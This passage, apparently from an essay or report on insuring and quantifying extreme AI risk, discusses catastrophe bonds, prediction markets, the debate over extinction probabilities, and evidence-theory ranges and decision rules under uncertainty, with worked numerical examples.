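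Reactor owners also insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which Trout and colleagues consider essential to the industry's self-regulation. Serious incidents became much rarer after operators began inspecting each other's plants, so a premium that was correct before Three Mile Island would have been too high a decade later. An insurer can start with a rough price and improve it by inspecting plants to find out which are dangerous. For AI, the nearest equivalent to inspection is performance testing.

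Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual for frontier AI developers. It would have very few members, all exposed to the same loss of public trust. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly just as customers and investors were leaving all five.

Government support also makes premiums a worse guide to risk. The Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net income, but a government that takes on a once-in-a-thousand-years loss will make money in almost every decade, whatever it charges. In terrorism insurance, some policies have no separate price for terrorism cover. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's form has a column for policies that include it at a disclosed charge of $0, which does not mean the insurers think an attack is impossible.

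### How $100 billion of damage becomes trillions

Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI disaster with around $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years. They give no probability for this scenario. For comparison, they cite two cyber catastrophe scenarios from the University of Cambridge, one of which has "stress test" in its title. A stress test estimates what would happen in a severe case, whether or not that case is likely.

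The trillions of dollars in losses come from an assumed economic slowdown in which companies stop adopting AI, investors sell their shares, regulators react and insurers withdraw cover. With annual output of about $30 trillion, a 2% shortfall in each of five years adds up to $3 trillion, or 30 times the $100 billion of direct damage. A one-year shortfall would cost $600 billion. The total therefore depends as much on the length of the slowdown as on its depth, and neither can be calculated from the direct damage.

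The main historical example is the attacks of September 2001. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses of life and property at $56 billion in 2026 dollars, and the total including lost output at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. The same ratio would turn $100 billion of direct damage into a total of $270 billion.

An AI disaster could have a larger multiple. Trout and colleagues report that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared, so a loss of confidence in AI could spread quickly through the economy. The losses after September 2001 might also have been much larger if the government hadn't intervened. These points make a multiple of 30 conceivable, but they don't show that it is likely. If investors were about to lose confidence in AI anyway, a disaster might only make share prices fall sooner, and it would be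 wrong to blame the disaster for the whole slowdown.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown would come from a lack of insurance. When insurers withdrew terrorism cover in 2001, airlines and builders couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded aircraft and stopped major construction projects. However, the research that Trout and colleagues cite attributes most of the total loss to fear and its effect on consumers. Better insurance might prevent some of the economic damage, but it wouldn't restore trust in AI.

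The direct damage in this scenario would qualify as the Forecasting Research Institute's middle-sized event, to which the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. Multiplying that 62% by several trillion dollars would be a serious mistake, because an accident that killed 50 people would also qualify, and most such accidents wouldn't cause a recession.

### Reading a probability from a catastrophe bond

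Catastrophe bonds pass extreme risks to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a regular return for taking the risk. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards paying for the damage.

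Investors want to earn more than their expected loss. Suppose an AI bond pays a spread of 9% a year on top of the interest from the safe assets, and investors typically demand a spread of three times the expected loss. The expected loss is then 9% ÷ 3, or 3% a year. If a catastrophe would wipe out the whole investment, the bond's price implies a 3% annual chance of one. If it would typically wipe out half, the implied chance is 6%.

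This calculation depends on the multiple, which nobody can observe for AI. AI Frontiers cites past multiples of roughly two to five, with higher ones for unfamiliar risks. It also defines the multiple differently, multiplying it by the expected loss and then adding the expected loss to the result. The table shows the expected annual loss that a 9% spread implies under both definitions.

| Multiple | If spread = multiple × expected loss | If spread = expected loss + multiple × expected loss |
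|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.25% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The same bond could therefore imply anything from 1.5% to 4.5% a year. That range is narrow for AI forecasts, but multiples from hurricane bonds may be too low for AI. A hurricane hardly affects the stock market, while an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, and investors would value a dollar two and a half times as much afterwards because they had lost money elsewhere. They would want about 5% a year just to break even. AI Frontiers suggests investors could offset some of this risk by betting against technology shares.

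The price also depends on how the contract defines a catastrophe. A bond that pays when a court awards damages is accurate but may take years to settle. One that pays when an AI system crosses a measurable threshold, such as gaining control of a certain amount of resources, is faster but may not pay out after a real disaster. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 3% and the contract covers 60% of catastrophes. If there is also a 0.5% chance that it pays out for something harmless, the total chance of a payout is 2.3%, and investors would price the bond on that figure however well they understood AI.

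AI Frontiers illustrates its proposal with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of four to six, which gives an annual payment of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, this would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The 2% is an assumption, so the resulting price isn't evidence for it. In the $100 billion scenario, $500 million would cover only 0.5% of the damage.

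Supporters hope that real trading would combine what many investors know. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and someone still has to make an expensive risk assessment before issuing the bond. If every investor relied on that assessment, the market price would mostly reflect one modeller's opinion. There would probably be little trading too, since catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. AI Frontiers argues that if nobody bought an AI bond at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers assumed. It could equally mean that investors didn't understand the contract.

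Several bonds would be more informative than one. If one paid out after $1 billion of AI losses, another after $10 billion and a third after $100 billion, their prices would give three points on an exceedance curve. But investors might demand higher multiples for the rarer events, which would make the tail look heavier than it is.

### Prediction markets and events nobody can collect on

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 5 cents suggests a probability of about 5%. Traders who think the probability is higher buy these "yes" contracts, and those who think it is lower buy "no" contracts, which pay $1 if the event doesn't happen.

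Carpenter and colleagues point out that most prediction markets use vague questions, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before a certain date. For AI, traders would also have to guess whether the organiser will blame an AI system for a disaster. A very precise question would avoid disputes over the outcome but cover only a small part of the risk. Small probabilities are also hard to price. A market with prices in whole cents can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%, and if few people trade, one buyer can move the price from 1 cent to 5.

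Sceptics have little reason to correct an inflated price if the date is far away. Suppose a "yes" contract on an AI catastrophe by the end of 2050 costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain that no catastrophe will happen. They can pay 95 cents for a "no" contract and receive $1 in about 24 years, a return of roughly 0.2% a year. In a savings account at 4%, the same 95 cents would grow to $2.43. If the market pays no interest and the trader has to wait until 2050, the "no" contract would match the savings account only at 39 cents or less. The price of "yes" could therefore rise to 61 cents before this trader had a financial reason to bet against it.

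For human extinction, the distortion lowers the price instead. A "yes" contract is worthless if everyone is dead, so even someone certain of extinction would have no financial reason to buy one. If a tenth of humanity died, most traders would live, but the market might not survive to pay them. If buyers think such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and that they would then have a 50% chance of being paid, a contract that pays $1 is worth at most 5 cents to them.

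The spread on an AI catastrophe bond could also leave out the risk of extinction entirely, even if it fully reflected the risk of a $10 billion failure. Investors who died would lose nothing more by having bought the bond, so they have no reason to charge for that risk.

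## Giving a range when one probability claims too much

We can't estimate the probability of human extinction from past losses or market prices. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the published estimates are guesses and that governments shouldn't base policy on them. A government owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, and it can't justify a restriction with a number that has no good reasons behind it.

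### The argument against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is shaky, and the estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

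The remaining option is to trust forecasters' judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the forecasters' written reasons contain speculation about how a disaster might happen, but no quantitative models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, also acknowledges that no standard method exists for calculating "p(doom)", the popular name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

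A good track record doesn't help much either, because it can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under the log score, and a trillion under the Brier score.

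Those figures are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, which makes it harder to separate skill from luck. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with probabilities below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. The tournament had 172, which is still far too few to detect the difference in skill.

### Which objections apply to insured losses

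Most of the argument is weaker for insured losses in the billions, because past software outages provide some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies, and they consider AI's economic effects easier to forecast than extinction. An insurer also doesn't have to justify its prices to the public, since customers can refuse to pay them, though a government that made AI insurance compulsory would have to justify that decision.

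Small probabilities are still hard to check, and competition doesn't solve this. An insurer that overestimates a risk tenfold may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but a rival could also be cheaper because it has underestimated the risk.

### Why people give numbers anyway

Decisions about a risk imply a probability even when nobody states one. An insurer that sells $1 billion of cover for $20 million a year is acting as if the chance of paying out in a given year is below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies by asking how large that increase would be.

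However, a decision reveals only a limit on the decision-maker's probability. The insurer would sell the policy whether it believed the chance was 1.9% or one in a million. So decisions require some view of the probability, but often not an exact one.

Numbers also make disagreements easier to examine. The reply imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second sees an 80% chance of such an attack, and would raise their estimate to 10.2%.

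The first person's numbers are inconsistent, although the reply doesn't mention this. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, already gives one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. Nobody could have found the mistake if that person had called the attack "worrying" and the catastrophe "very unlikely".

Finally, forecasters can test parts of their reasoning. According to *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, people who are repeatedly surprised by AI's progress deserve less trust when they dismiss its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are testable, but object that passing an exam or a benchmark is weak evidence of AI's effects on the world. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't predict people's views on long-run risk. Such tests are more useful for insured losses, because an insurer can check forecasts of how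 often providers fail, and for how long, against actual failures.

### A die with three hidden faces

An analyst can still use numbers while recording how much evidence is missing. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Their estimate of the chance of rolling a star depends on what they assume about the faces they haven't seen.

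| Assumption about the hidden faces | Chance of a star |
|---|---|
| None has a star | 1/6, or 17% |
| One in three has a star, like the visible faces | 1/3, or 33% |
| Each has an even chance of a star | 5/12, or 42% |
| All have stars | 4/6, or 67% |

The lower probability is the smallest value compatible with what the person knows, here 17%, and the upper probability is the largest, 67%. The person can work out both from the visible faces alone, but choosing a single number between them requires a guess about the hidden faces.

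Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, describes the same situation in terms of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. For a star, belief is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6, because two of the six faces are known to be blank. The gap of 3/6 represents ignorance. Once the person has seen every face, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

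Lohn converts evidence into a probability by dividing the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it, which leaves out ignorance. Lohn applies this to the Forecasting Research Institute's project with people who disagreed about AI risk, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 25%. That 25% could describe very different states of knowledge.

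| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 25% | 99.7% |

In the second row, the forecaster knows almost nothing, and research could change their mind completely. Nobody asked the group which row was closer to their view. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

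The word "plausible" can be confusing here because it is used in two ways, neither of which gives a probability. In evidence theory, a claim with no evidence on either side has a plausibility of 100%. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the word to describe the strength and direction of the evidence. They rate loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses.

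*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much someone knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who wants to know how well the forecaster understands the coin can ask. This is right for a single toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is one in 1,024 with the fair coin and one in 11 with the other coin if every bias is equally likely. An insurer with many policies is in effect betting on many tosses, so it needs to know which kind of coin it has. It could put a probability distribution on the bias, as the one in 11 calculation does, but Lohn objects that such distributions often assume a shape that nobody can justify.

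### Combining experts by evidence theory

Suppose one expert is 15% certain that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% certain. Lohn shows that the combined result depends heavily on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean, and on how the analyst treats conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

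| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |

When the remainder is ignorance, the experts' evidence doesn't conflict. The chance that both experts' evidence fails is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, so the combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. When the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, both experts lean towards safety, and Dempster's rule treats their views as two independent reasons to expect safety.

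Bayes' theorem also gives 4.2% if the chance of a catastrophe was 50% before either expert spoke. If that chance was 1%, estimates of 15% and 20% would both be evidence of danger, and two independent experts would raise the probability to about 81%. Neither figure is suitable for AI experts, who aren't independent because they mostly rely on the same evidence. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17%.

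*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) warns that Dempster's rule can also produce absurd results. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a faulty update caused an outage, and another is 99% sure it was a cyberattack. Each gives the remaining 1% to a hardware fault. Because a hardware fault is the only explanation that both allow, Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives it 0.01% and counts the remaining 99.99% as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges these paradoxes and warns that belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability, especially after combining conflicting evidence.

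### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Analysts can also use ranges when they know the probability of each event but not how the events are related. Suppose one AI provider has a 10% chance of a serious failure next year and another has a 20% chance. For any two events with probabilities a and b,

P(both) is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

P(at least one) is between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b)

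| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| At least one fails | 20% | 28% | 30% |

Both providers fail in at most 10% of years, because the more reliable one fails no more often than that. The figure reaches 10% if every cause that brings down the more reliable provider also brings down the other. If the two never fail in the same year, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 30%.

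An insurer that assumes independence can't be far wrong about the chance that at least one provider fails, but it could underestimate the chance that both fail by a factor of five. If the insurer knows that a failure at one provider never makes a failure at the other less likely, the ranges narrow to 2–10% for both failing and 20–28% for at least one failing. This is usually a reasonable assumption for AI providers because they share clouds and attackers.

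The bounds also work when the inputs are ranges. If the two probabilities are 5–15% and 10–30%, the chance that both providers fail is between 0% and 15%, and the chance that at least one fails is between 10% and 45%.

### How to decide with a range

Suppose an insurer thinks a provider failure has a 1% to 5% chance per year and would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million to $50 million per year. If the insurer charges $50 million, the premium covers expected claims anywhere in the range, but clients may refuse to pay what could be five times the expected cost. If research lowered the upper end to 2%, the insurer could cut the premium by $30 million, so it has a reason to pay for such research.

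If the insurer can afford to lose only $200 million, it can also cap its total payments for one event at that amount, which protects it whether the true probability is 1% or 5%.

A regulator could look for an option whose worst result is tolerable. Suppose a new AI model has a 0.1% to 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Unrestricted release would bring $3 billion in benefits. A staged release, which gives a small group access first, would bring $2 billion and cut the chance of that damage by 80%.

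| Option | Net benefit if the chance is 0.1% | Net benefit if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | $2.9 billion | −$2 billion |
| Staged release | $2.0 billion | $1 billion |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Staged release has the best worst-case result, so the regulator could choose it without deciding where in the range the true probability lies. If the probability turned out to be 0.1%, the regulator would have given up about $0.9 billion. That is also the most the regulator should pay for a test that reveals the true probability, because learning that it was 5% wouldn't change the decision.

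This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* replies by asking "what range?" Someone still has to decide how high the range goes, and in the example that affects the regulator's choice. If the upper end were 20%, staged release would lose $2 billion at that end, and the regulator would choose no release.

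Another approach is to find the probability at which the decision would change. Staged release beats unrestricted release when the chance of disaster is above 1.25%, and beats no release when it is below 10%. A panel that couldn't agree on a probability might agree that it lies between those two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes this approach to extinction. It examines how high a risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove it, rather than predicting the probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions.

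Break-even probabilities are less helpful when the loss is almost unlimited. Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of extinction. If we value eight billion lives at $1.25 million each, the policy is worth adopting when that chance is above two in a million. Counting all future generations would lower the threshold so much further that almost any precaution would be worth adopting. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God.

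Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, list formal methods for such decisions. Info-gap theory measures how wrong an estimate could be before an option became unacceptable. If the regulator's best estimate were 1%, staged release would still break even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Robust decision making tests options against many possible futures. Kutej and Rass found that ordinary probability still dominates risk management and that organisations make limited use of the alternatives.

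### When the range is too wide

A range that assumes no more than the evidence supports can be too wide to guide a choice. If each of the Delphi panel's 24 risks has a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and the analyst assumes nothing about dependence, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 5% to 100%. For the five-step attack, where each step has a 30% chance of success, the same approach gives an overall chance between 0% and 30%. An insurer that used the 99.7% plausibility in Lohn's example to price $1 billion of cover would charge $997 million, which no buyer would pay.

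The ends of a range also depend on the most extreme estimates. If a regulator always plans for the upper end, one expert who raises it from 5% to 20% can change the decision, even if the rest of the panel disagrees. Leaving that expert out brings back the problem of deciding whom to trust.

Ranges are harder to score than single probabilities, because the organiser has to reward narrow ranges as well as correct ones. Lohn also concedes that experts may estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, since they have less practice. When a government has to divide a fixed budget between two dangers, and the probability of each could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, the ranges alone don't show which should get more money.
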